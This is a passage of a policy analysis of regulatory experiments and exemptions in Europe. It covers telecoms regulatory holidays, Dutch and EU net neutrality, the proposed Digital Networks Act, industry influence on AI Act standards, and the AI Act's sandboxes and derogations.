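Germany had granted itself this looser kind of derogation. The Commission began proceedings within days of the law taking effect and sued later that year. On 3 December 2009, in case C-424/07, the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law. The 2002 framework required an independent regulator to weigh competition, investment and consumers' interests in each case, but the German parliament had restricted the regulator's choice in advance and put investment first. The exemption also bypassed the Article 7 procedure.

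There was a serious argument for the holiday. A company that builds a risky network and must share it at cost bears the losses if it fails, while its rivals share the benefit if it succeeds. Germany could have tested this argument by exempting the new network in some cities for a few years and comparing investment and prices there with those in other cities. Instead, its exemption had no end date and nobody had to report on its effects, so other countries would have learned little from the law even if it had survived.

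The case is the clearest example of regulatory capture in European telecoms. The exemption benefited Deutsche Telekom, whose largest shareholder wrote the law. But the capture was only partial, because in June 2007 the regulator still ordered the company to let rivals use the underground ducts that led to its street cabinets.

Spain's regulator achieved something similar by legal means. In January 2009 it required the incumbent, Telefónica, to offer rivals wholesale broadband only up to 30 megabits per second, which left faster services on the new network unregulated. The Commission had criticised the draft but could not veto the limit, because it was part of a remedy. Regulators elsewhere could read the Spanish reasoning and the Commission's reply, so the decision was much more useful as an experiment than the German law.

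### Net neutrality from The Hague to Brussels

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike, whatever its source or content. In spring 2011 the Dutch incumbent KPN, which was losing income from text messages, announced that mobile customers would have to pay extra to use apps such as WhatsApp. The lower house of parliament voted to ban such charges that June, and the Senate approved the ban in May 2012. Slovenia passed its own net neutrality law that December.

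The Dutch law also barred providers from setting prices according to the apps that customers used. This ruled out *zero-rating*, in which data from an app the provider chooses does not count against the customer's monthly allowance. For example, if a provider zero-rates its partner's music service, customers can stream from it all month without using their allowance, but data from rival services does count. In January 2015 the Dutch regulator fined Vodafone €200,000 for zero-rating a television app.

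| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch law passes | May 2012 | |
| Slovenian law passes | December 2012 | 7 months |
| Commission proposes EU rules | September 2013 | 9 months |
| Parliament and Council adopt the regulation | November 2015 | 2 years 2 months |
| Court of Justice first rules on zero-rating | September 2020 | 4 years 10 months |
| Court rules on zero-rating in general | September 2021 | 1 year |
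| BEREC rewrites its guidelines | June 2022 | 9 months |

The EU regulation banned blocking and slowing down particular services, with narrow exceptions. The better evidence for it came from BEREC, whose members had surveyed providers across Europe and reported in 2012 that at least a fifth of mobile users had contracts restricting internet calls. Lawmakers were not responding to measured results from the Netherlands or Slovenia, whose laws had applied for less than a year when the Commission made its proposal. Those laws mainly helped by making inaction less attractive. The regulation's preamble describes national measures as a problem because they could fragment the internal market.

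#### A stricter law gives way to a looser one

The 2015 regulation did not mention zero-rating. It let providers and customers agree on prices and data volumes as long as this did not limit customers' rights. BEREC issued its first guidelines in August 2016, telling regulators to judge most offers case by case. The Netherlands, which had voted against the regulation, kept its ban on price discrimination.

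In December 2016 the Dutch regulator used the national ban to stop T-Mobile from zero-rating music. A Rotterdam court overturned the order in April 2017 because the stricter Dutch rule conflicted with the EU regulation, so the move to common rules removed a protection that the Netherlands had pioneered.

Regulators disagreed about what the common rule allowed. The Swedish and Hungarian authorities acted against offers that kept zero-rated apps running at full speed after the data allowance ran out, while other apps slowed down or stopped. Germany's regulator accepted the basic idea of Deutsche Telekom's StreamOn, which zero-rated music and video, but objected to some of its terms. Zero-rating spread in the meantime, and for more than five years national regulators applied the same regulation differently.

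The Court of Justice ended most of this divergence. In September 2020, in a case about Telenor's offers in Hungary, it ruled that a provider may not slow or block other apps while favouring the ones it selects. A year later, in three German cases about Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, it found that zero-rating chosen apps in itself breaks the duty of equal treatment, because it distinguishes between kinds of traffic for commercial reasons. The German regulator then ordered both companies to end their offers, and BEREC changed its guidelines in June 2022.

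Net neutrality therefore became a common European rule, which eventually came close to the original Dutch one. But this took ten years, and for more than four of them the Dutch could not enforce their own ban. A country that pioneers a strict AI safety rule could face the same risk in a treaty negotiation unless the treaty sets a minimum standard and lets members exceed it.

### The Digital Networks Act

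On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed to put most EU telecoms law into one regulation, the Digital Networks Act. It would replace the 2018 code and BEREC's founding law and take over the net neutrality rules. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*, a summary of the proposal, the Commission wants to overcome the division into 27 national markets, which makes it hard for operators to grow and invest.

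| Subject | Present law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies for powerful companies | The national regulator chooses, with few Commission vetoes | The Commission could veto several kinds, and regulators would have to justify going beyond light remedies |
| Entering a market | Companies follow each country's procedure | One notification would cover the whole EU, and the regulator that received it would be in charge of enforcement |
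| Mobile frequencies | Countries issue licences for a fixed term | Licences would normally be unlimited, and the Commission could veto national plans |
| Satellite services | Countries authorise them | The EU would authorise them |
| Net neutrality | Countries may add their own monitoring and transparency duties | Countries would lose that freedom, and the Commission could clarify the rules for new services |
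| Old copper networks | Companies decide when to close them, under the regulator's supervision | Countries would have to phase them out between 2030 and 2035, with exceptions |

These changes would centralise regulation without much prior experiment. For example, the proposed EU-wide product for access to incumbents' networks does not yet have technical or economic specifications. The regulators' body, BEREC (2026), doubts that countries with such different wholesale markets could agree on them soon. It also found no analysis of demand or economic justification for the plan to create European phone numbers.

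BEREC's members would lose powers under the act, so they are not neutral judges, but their specific warnings still deserve an answer. If one country's regulator supervises a company across the EU, companies can choose to register where supervision is weakest. The act would also end the Commission's duty to recommend which markets regulators should examine, so regulators would find it harder to justify intervening there.

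The proposal would also make experiments like the Dutch one harder. In many areas it would set the maximum as well as the minimum level of customer protection, and BEREC fears that countries could then not respond to new problems. Its legal basis is Article 114, which lets a country introduce a new, stricter law only on evidence about the environment or the workplace. If providers invented a new form of zero-rating in 2030, a government could seldom act first and show other countries the results.

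#### Who objects, and who gains

Governments began to resist the Digital Networks Act before the Commission published its text. In a joint paper of 26 November 2025, six of them asked for a directive instead of a regulation, which would leave them more freedom, according to LexisNexis' *EU Digital Networks Act* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Digital Networks Act* (2026), a progress report from June, records wide support for the act's aims, but also governments' worries about companies seeking out lenient regulators, about "proven, high-quality national safeguards" and about how much the Commission would decide later in implementing acts.

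Frequencies are the most contested subject. Even a licence with a limited term would run for at least 40 years and renew automatically at the holder's request, as BEREC (2026) explains in its June opinion. BEREC argues that the proposals favour existing licence holders and make it harder for others to compete. Those holders support the proposals. In *Telecom operators call on Ireland’s EU Presidency to turn Europe’s connectivity agenda*, Connect Europe, the association of the big operators, asked the Council to keep the move to unlimited licences. Regulators would also learn little from such long licences, because they could not reassign the frequencies and see whether someone else used them better.

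National officials who advise the Commission on frequencies oppose moving powers to the EU and merging much of their group's work with BEREC's in a new agency, according to Telecompaper's *EU radio spectrum advisor questions proposed licensing reforms*. The Irish regulator, ComReg (2026), welcomed their opinion and BEREC's. Irish ministers have chaired the Council's negotiations since July on the proposal their own regulator has helped to criticise.

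Governments support some transfers of power to the EU. They have agreed that it should license one band of satellite frequencies and reserve most of it for European companies, under a separate regulation (Telecompaper's *EU members confirm plan to reserve 2 GHz spectrum for local players*). A satellite covers many countries at once, so 27 separate licences make little sense. Frontier AI models also cross borders easily, which is a better argument for a common authority than the wish for uniform rules.

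#### Network fees return

Operators have long wanted the large online platforms to pay for the traffic they send. The Commission left these *network fees* out of its proposed Digital Networks Act, a decision that lasted about nine months. Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of “network fees”* described the proposal as closer to "a reorganised status quo" than an overhaul.

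Michał Kobosko, the Parliament's lead negotiator, has proposed a new category for companies that account for at least 2 per cent of internet traffic to users in the EU at peak hours. Operators could take these companies to mandatory dispute resolution. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, calls the threshold arbitrary and sees the plan as reviving demands the incumbents' association has made since 2012. The article appeared on a blog of the platforms' industry association, so both sides have money at stake.

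Lobbyists are also divided over the net neutrality rules. Mobile operators want the EU to withdraw more of what they consider overlapping regulation, while internet rights, media and consumer groups want it to keep the existing law unchanged (Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*).

#### Where the act stands

By June 2026 the Council's working party had not gone through the rules on frequencies or network access article by article. At a ministers' meeting on 9 June, several countries criticised the act's centralisation and asked for more time (Szczepanski, 2026, *Digital Networks Act*). The Irish presidency nevertheless made progress on the act one of its priorities (Tar, 2026, *Ireland targets progress on digital simplification package, DNA*).

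The Parliament began to set out its position in late October, as Kobosko's draft neared the amendment stage in committee (heise online, *Digital Networks Act*, 2026). Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, they must agree on a common text. Their last overhaul of telecoms law took more than two years from proposal to adoption and left most decisions about remedies to the national regulators.

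## Who controls an experiment, the regulator or the regulated?

Firms know their products better than regulators do, which lets them influence a pilot's result even when nobody behaves improperly. Rangoni argues in *Governing Tech Giants* that accounts of experimentalist governance tend to treat it as problem-solving and often overlook how it redistributes power among firms, regulators and others. Britain's financial sandbox helped firms raise money, but its evaluators measured little about customers. Chinese officials mostly tested policies in prosperous places and then expected the same results everywhere.

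### How a firm can steer a test

Suppose that, for two years, a government lets companies sell AI software for screening job applicants without the usual outside audit, to find out whether audits are needed. Companies decide whether to join, and careful ones have the least to fear from officials watching them. If officials find few problems, that may be because careless companies did not join.

The officials also depend on the companies' records. Rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision, so officials won't learn much from complaints. Before the trial starts, somebody has to define what counts as an unfair result, and the companies' engineers will probably suggest tests that their products already pass. They might compare scores for men and women but leave out age. Firms had a similar chance to influence the rules in the EU's emissions working groups, where they supplied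 the data behind the limits.

By the end of the two years, the companies have customers who bought the software because it was cheap and quick to install. They will lobby to keep the exemption, much as the working-time opt-out gained defenders once employers depended on it.

AI companies have a further advantage because they help to build the tests. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI also design and promote many of the evaluations used to judge it. Scores on these evaluations serve both as advertising and as evidence for or against regulation.

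### Capture or honest dependence?

None of this proves regulatory capture. A regulator that refused to listen to the industry would write worse rules, and a rule that suits firms may also be good.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it. Carpenter had earlier used a model of product approval to show that a regulator can favour established firms without being captured, because it has learned more about them.

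Germany's regulatory holiday meets the standard fairly well, because Deutsche Telekom asked for the exemption and the law put investment ahead of regulators' other aims. European electricity suggests the opposite, because the generators' association changed its position after the auction trials, as one would expect if the evidence was influencing the industry.

The most useful evidence of whether industry has captured a regulator comes from cases where a firm's interests conflict with the test results. Officials who rely on industry in good faith will sometimes rule against it, and will check its figures against another source when they can. If they never do either, and every late change to the success criteria makes the test easier to pass, capture is the better explanation. Outsiders can check this only if officials publish the criteria before the trial and any changes afterwards.

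### What Britain's financial sandbox showed

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened its sandbox in 2016 and took in firms in batches. An applicant had to show that its product was genuinely new, could benefit consumers and needed a live test. Accepted firms then tried their products on a limited number of real customers, often under a restricted licence and with safeguards agreed beforehand. The authority could give a firm individual guidance, waive some of its own rules (but not EU law) or promise not to take enforcement action over the test.

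The authority's own review, *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), covered the first year. The authority accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied, and 41 went on to test. About 90 per cent of those that finished testing in the first batch were moving toward a wider launch, and about a third had significantly changed their business model because of what they learned. These results are a good argument for sandboxes, since a firm can correct a mistake more cheaply with a few hundred customers than with a million. However, the authority was judging its own scheme and had chosen the firms for their promise.

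Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, made a better comparison. Firms entered the sandbox in batches, so the researchers could compare those already in it with those outside it. After entry, firms raised 15 per cent more capital than those that did not enter, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. The researchers attributed these results partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors being less worried about what they didn't know about a firm.

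The second explanation is also the basis for the main charge against sandboxes. Investors may be correctly learning that a regulator has looked at the product and found a lawful way to sell it. Or they may be treating admission as a seal of approval that the regulator never meant to give. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call this *riskwashing*, because supervision makes a product look less risky than it is. The Regulatory Review reports a similar criticism, that the sandbox creates a "façade" of legitimacy without dealing with risks to the whole financial system.

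Funding figures can't settle this argument, because funding would rise under either explanation. Researchers would need to track how customers fared. If firms that had been through the sandbox later had fewer complaints, losses and enforcement cases than similar firms, the seal would be deserved. Neither evaluation made that comparison or counted the rules that the authority changed because of a test. More than fifty countries have nevertheless set up their own sandboxes. The British results are encouraging for a country that wants more start-ups, but they offer almost no evidence about which financial rule works best.

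### Trials in favourable places

Governments can mislead themselves even without industry influence. China's central ministries often try a policy in selected provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to apply it nationally. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980.

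In more than 80 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites were more economically developed than the average place. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to officials at different levels of government wanting different things from a trial. Local politicians hoping for promotion also put extra resources into making the experiments succeed, an effort other places could not match once the policy applied to the whole country.

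A trial held only in rich counties can be misleading. Suppose a reform costs 5 per resident and brings a benefit of 10 in rich counties and 2 in the rest. The trial would show a net gain of 5. But if one county in five is rich, the average benefit across the country is 3.6, so the national policy would lose 1.4 per resident.

The central government could have corrected for this by expecting less of the policy in poorer places, but Wang and Yang found that it did not do so fully, so the bias carried over into national policy. Trials in favourable places are still useful for rejecting ideas, because a policy that fails in a rich, well-run city will probably fail elsewhere, but successful trials in such places are much harder to interpret.

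The same bias would affect a group of countries comparing AI rules. A government that volunteers to test a demanding rule probably has money, trained inspectors and a political reason to want the rule to succeed. If its outside tests of AI models catch serious faults, a country with three inspectors can't expect to do as well by copying the statute. China's central government could have chosen the sites at random, but sovereign states volunteer, so anyone comparing their results has to record how much each spent and how many staff it had.

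### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Firms have their most direct influence on AI rules where they help write them. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, on matters like risk management and data quality. It leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm need not follow these standards, but if it does, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standards cover.

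Two private organisations do this work for AI: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

| Step | Who decides | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | It consults bodies representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment |
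| Drafting | Experts in working groups, by consensus | Commission officials observe and advise on the law |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies vote | Anyone can comment, usually through a national body |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies, unless CEN and CENELEC skip this step after a positive enquiry | Partner organisations have no vote |
| Assessment and publication | The Commission | Its research centre advises |
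| Later objection | The Commission | A member state or the European Parliament can ask it to withdraw a standard |

A harmonised standard takes legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has a right to read them. Standard-setting is a form of consolidation, since national delegations agree on one text that then applies across the EU. But the delegations mostly start from companies' practice and existing international standards, and seldom from a comparison of what different national laws achieved.

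#### What the critics counted

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for members of JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. The group found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM.

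Its interviews are more revealing than the count. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has an office, and so appear in several delegations. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present the position agreed in their own country. One official estimated that at most five people on a national committee write standards.

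The European Commission gave the opposite picture in February 2026, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The two counts use different categories, so a consultant who calls himself independent could count as industry in one but not in the other. Both samples may also be unrepresentative, since one covers people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and the other covers people who answer questionnaires about diversity. Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform and the membership list there records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission itself holds no official statistics.

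The European Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build the systems, and that firms are the main users of the result. It added that the association for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, while the European trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers of the committee. The Commission's earlier reply to the campaigners, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies.

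#### One attempt that failed

A dispute over quality management is the best available test of whether large firms control the European committee. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Its editor, a Microsoft employee, also became the European committee's editor on the subject. According to an expert who sat on both the global and European committees, big American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard.

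ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission judged the international standard unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted. This produced a separate European standard, EN 18286, but the argument took more than a year. By Carpenter and Moss's test, industry had a clear interest and, if the expert is right, made an organised effort, but policy did not move where the firms wanted.

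The finished standard, EN 18286, has a weakness that has little to do with who had the most influence over it. It tells a company how to organise and document its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) recommends it as a practical framework for showing conformity. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards about process tend to make it harder to enforce an outcome. For example, a firm could complete every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased product.

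#### Who gains from delay?

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they asked for a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts. This was quicker, but it favoured people whose employers could already afford to send them.

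EN 18286 was the first standard for the EU AI Act to gain legal effect, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development a week later.

By then, lawmakers had also postponed the rules. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed standards among the reasons the burden on firms was heavier than expected. Most rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery apply from August 2028. Firms therefore gained time from delays to standards that their own employees were helping to write.

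Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the work to keep it in the global bodies, but nobody has shown this. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. These problems look more like the result of a hard task than of sabotage. Standards bodies had also never had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements before. But if missing standards postpone firms' obligations, firms benefit from the delay whether or not they caused it, and they have little reason to hurry.

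### What could keep a test honest?

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public, as they are for the Commission's own expert groups. The European Commission replied that expert groups must be free of conflicts of interest, so the same rules would shut out the companies that build AI. This is a fair argument against excluding companies but a weak one against disclosure, because experts can declare an interest and still take part. The Commission's stronger argument is that CEN and CENELEC sell their standards, and publishing the preparatory papers could harm their business.

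The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* shows that in April 2026 she was still asking whether the Commission could legally require more openness. She closed the case on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

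EU funding for civil society is the safeguard that already exists. Each year the EU gives consumer representatives about €1.37 million, environmental groups €833,000 and trade unions €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. This pays for people who can argue in the working groups, where experts decide by consensus. Only the national bodies can vote on the standards. In the enquiry on EN 18286, 17 partner organisations could comment while countries voted, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Funding seats on the national committees would probably do more. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two civil-society members out of 89 on Britain's committee.

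Independent evaluators would help most with the information problem. They would need to choose the success criteria before the test, get the raw data and be paid by someone other than the firm. Prifti et al. propose a similar approach for standards, called *experimental standardisation*, in which researchers would test a draft and measure its effects before anyone adopted it. For example, two groups of companies could build the same hiring tool, one following the draft standard and one not, and the evaluators would compare how biased the results were. This would take time, which the committee doesn't have, but it would bring evidence about outcomes into a process that now relies mostly on expert opinion.

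Expiry dates, like those once attached to Denmark's nitrite approvals, counter the lobbying that follows a test. An exemption for an AI firm could lapse unless an independent evaluator published results that justified it. The date helps only if lawmakers let it take effect. EU lawmakers moved the AI Act's deadline when it approached and the standards were still missing.

Public authorities could also take back the work of writing standards. Yeung and Shaw argue that the Commission should preside over the rules for politically contested digital products through *common specifications*, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, and the threat of such specifications could work as a penalty default, because rules written by officials with less technical knowledge might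 be clumsy for everyone. But the threat was weak, since the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, add that the Commission has robust ways to interfere in standard-setting but could damage the system's legitimacy by using them.

Frontier AI changes faster than any of these committees work. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that the traditional international bodies should handle well-established issues and leave new technical questions to faster partners. They discuss candidates including government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies. A consortium can write a test specification in far less time than a committee of national delegations,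 but its members are the companies the specification would apply to, and no consumer group or trade union has a guaranteed seat.

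## What have AI sandboxes and exemptions taught so far?

AI sandboxes have taught companies how to follow rules but have taught governments little about whether the rules are any good. The AI Act requires every EU country to have a sandbox, but at the last count only Spain's was running, and the requirements companies practise meeting there will not bind anyone until December 2027. The Act's exemptions produce even less evidence because few of them require anyone to report results. Utah comes closer to testing the rules themselves because it can lift a state rule for a single company.

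The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people for their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Makers of chatbots and image generators have lighter duties, mainly to let people know they are dealing with AI, and most other software faces no new rules. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heaviest for the most capable models. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The *AI Office*, part of the Commission, supervises the general-purpose models. Each member state has one representative on the *AI Board*, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently.

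### From application to exit report

Suppose a small firm has written software that helps banks decide who gets a loan, a use the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. If the firm applies to a national sandbox, the authority must answer within three months. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the entry criteria must be fair and transparent, and access is free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs.

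The firm and the officials then agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets out the goals, methods, conditions and timetable. The firm develops and tries out its software for a limited time, while the officials explain what the Act requires and look for risks to safety and fundamental rights. The officials may let the firm test the software on real loan applicants if both sides first agree on safeguards. If a serious risk appears and the firm can't reduce it, the officials can stop the test.

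The main legal benefit of an AI Act sandbox is protection from fines. Under *Article 57*, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Data-protection and other authorities that helped supervise the test must also refrain from fines under their own laws. Participants also get advice, but the Act's requirements stay the same and they must still pay for any harm they cause.

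At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an *exit report* on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. The firm can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and supervisors and certifiers must take it positively into account. Officials may therefore be reluctant to write a harsh report about a company they have spent months advising.

### Does anyone have to act on the lessons?

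*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists "regulatory learning" as one of the sandboxes' aims and says that all AI innovators will be able to use the results. The EU AI Act provides only weak means of achieving this.

The Commission and the AI Board may read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the public may read it only if the firm and the authority both agree. Firms with bad results have the most reason to refuse. Suppose ten firms finish their tests and four find serious problems. If three of those four keep their reports private and the other firms share theirs, officials in Brussels will find a serious problem in only one of the seven reports they read.

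The national authority's yearly report is a better channel. The authority must send it to the AI Office and the Board, starting a year after the sandbox opens, and publish at least a summary. The report must cover incidents and lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act, so officials in Madrid, for example, can formally report a requirement they think is unworkable.

However, nobody has to respond to the yearly reports, and the Commission has to take them into account only "where appropriate". The treaty rule on stricter national laws is stronger, because after approving a derogation the Commission must immediately examine whether to change the common rule. The Commission's next scheduled evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029, and it must propose amendments then only if it finds them necessary.

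The Commission would find the reports hard to use even if it studied them carefully, because every participant works toward the same requirements. Officials may learn that a document takes six weeks to write. To learn whether it made a firm's loan software fairer, they would have to compare the firm with a similar one that did not write the document, and the Act does not ask for such comparisons.

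### One working sandbox

The 2026 amendment to the Act gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. Several countries may run one together. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note by Marcelin, cites the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern's August 2025 count, which covers 26 of the 27 countries. Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not said what they planned. The Regulatory Review still found only one in operation in 2026.

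Spain set up its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a draft, and admitted 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, drew on this experience to publish 16 guides on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The guides are not binding, but a company in any country can use them, and they are the most useful thing an AI Act sandbox has produced.

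The guides explain how to meet each requirement. To judge which requirements are worth their cost, a government would need different information, such as what each one cost the 12 participants and which faults it revealed.

Lawmakers did not rely on Spain's experience when they revised the Act. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation has many paragraphs on how sandboxes should work but includes no findings from any sandbox. This was hard to avoid because Spain published its guidance after the Commission had proposed the amendment.

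Postponing the high-risk requirements also makes a sandbox less attractive, because protection from fines for breaking them is worth little until they apply. A firm would enter now mainly for the advice.

#### Common rules for the sandboxes

The Commission must also adopt common rules on how all the sandboxes work. It published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft gives small firms priority and free entry but lets authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The European Data Protection Supervisor was still commenting on a draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). A committee of member states must consider the rules before the Commission can adopt them.

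In July lawmakers required the rules to also cover how authorities govern the sandboxes, including the role of data-protection authorities and how countries coordinate. Authorities that began early therefore had to design their sandboxes and hire and train staff without knowing the final rules.

The same amendment lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI inside online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Small firms and slightly larger ones get priority, although few small firms train general-purpose models and none runs a platform of that size. The AI Office doesn't have to open the sandbox. If it did, and the large developers joined, it could see capable systems before their release, which no national sandbox is likely to do.

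### Could firms pick the softest sandbox?

Under the Act, any provider that meets the criteria can use a sandbox in any EU country, and participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies might choose the less stringent ones. The maker of the loan software, for example, could go to an understaffed authority and use its exit report in the other 26 countries. The telecoms regulators raised a similar objection to the Digital Networks Act.

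Companies' choice of authority would also distort the evidence. If most firms avoided the careful authorities, many of the EU's reports would come from places where officials looked least thoroughly for problems.

Nobody has shown that this happens, and one working sandbox is too few to show it. The exit report is also not a certificate. But most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including loan software, don't need an outside certificate, because the Act lets makers assess their own systems. For these systems, the exit report may be the only record of an official examining the product closely.

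The remedies so far rely on common procedures. The Commission's rules are to set shared principles for entry, monitoring and exit, and national authorities must coordinate through the AI Board. Where appropriate, they must also cooperate with each other on tests in real-world conditions. But the same article requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible. Governments want sandboxes that suit their own industries, so the common principles may be fairly general.

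The telecoms procedure offers a stronger remedy. An authority could give the others a month to comment on its draft exit report, then answer their comments before signing it. Officials would then have to defend a lenient judgement to colleagues in other countries who know the subject. More officials would see each firm's product, so some firms would probably choose not to take part.

### What the exemptions teach

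The Act also contains several departures from its own rules.

| Departure | What it allows | What someone must report |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Police may scan public places in real time for three purposes, if national law permits it | Each use to national authorities, and yearly figures to the Commission |
| Emergency release | An authority may let a high-risk system onto its national market before the assessment is finished | Each authorisation, to the Commission and the other countries |
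| Simpler quality management | Small and medium-sized firms may meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way | Nothing |
| Reuse of personal data | Sandbox participants may develop certain AI systems in the public interest with data that someone collected for another purpose | A short public summary of most projects |
| National security and defence | The Act does not apply | Nothing |
| Research, and testing before release | The Act does not apply | Nothing |

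Live facial recognition comes closest to allowing a real comparison between countries, because some will permit it and others won't. The Act generally bans police from using it in public places. A country may pass a law allowing its use to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent attack or threat to life, or to locate suspects of listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in an urgent case police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours. The Commission must publish figures and reconsider the list of banned practices every year.

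The figures reported under the EU AI Act will do little to show whether the exception for police use of live identification is worth having. The Act requires reporting of the number of decisions on police requests and their outcome, but not how often the software picked out the wrong person or whether the police found the one they wanted. Some uses may not be reported at all, because a government that classes its system as something other than live identification has nothing to report under this rule. In March 2025, Hungary extended police facial recognition to people who attend banned marches, such as Budapest Pride, and lawyers argued over whether that counted as live identification.

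Emergency release has a better check, because other countries and the Commission have 15 days to object. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the firm must still complete the assessment. The exception therefore speeds up the procedure but does not provide a test of whether the procedure is needed. Nobody has had reason to use the exception, since the requirements do not yet apply.

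The exception for small firms shows how easily lawmakers can widen a derogation without evidence. The original Act let firms with fewer than ten staff meet part of the quality-management requirement in a simplified way. In 2026 lawmakers extended this to firms with up to 249 staff, saying it would help more innovators comply. No firm of any size had yet had to meet the requirement, so lawmakers could not have known whether the simplified version worked.

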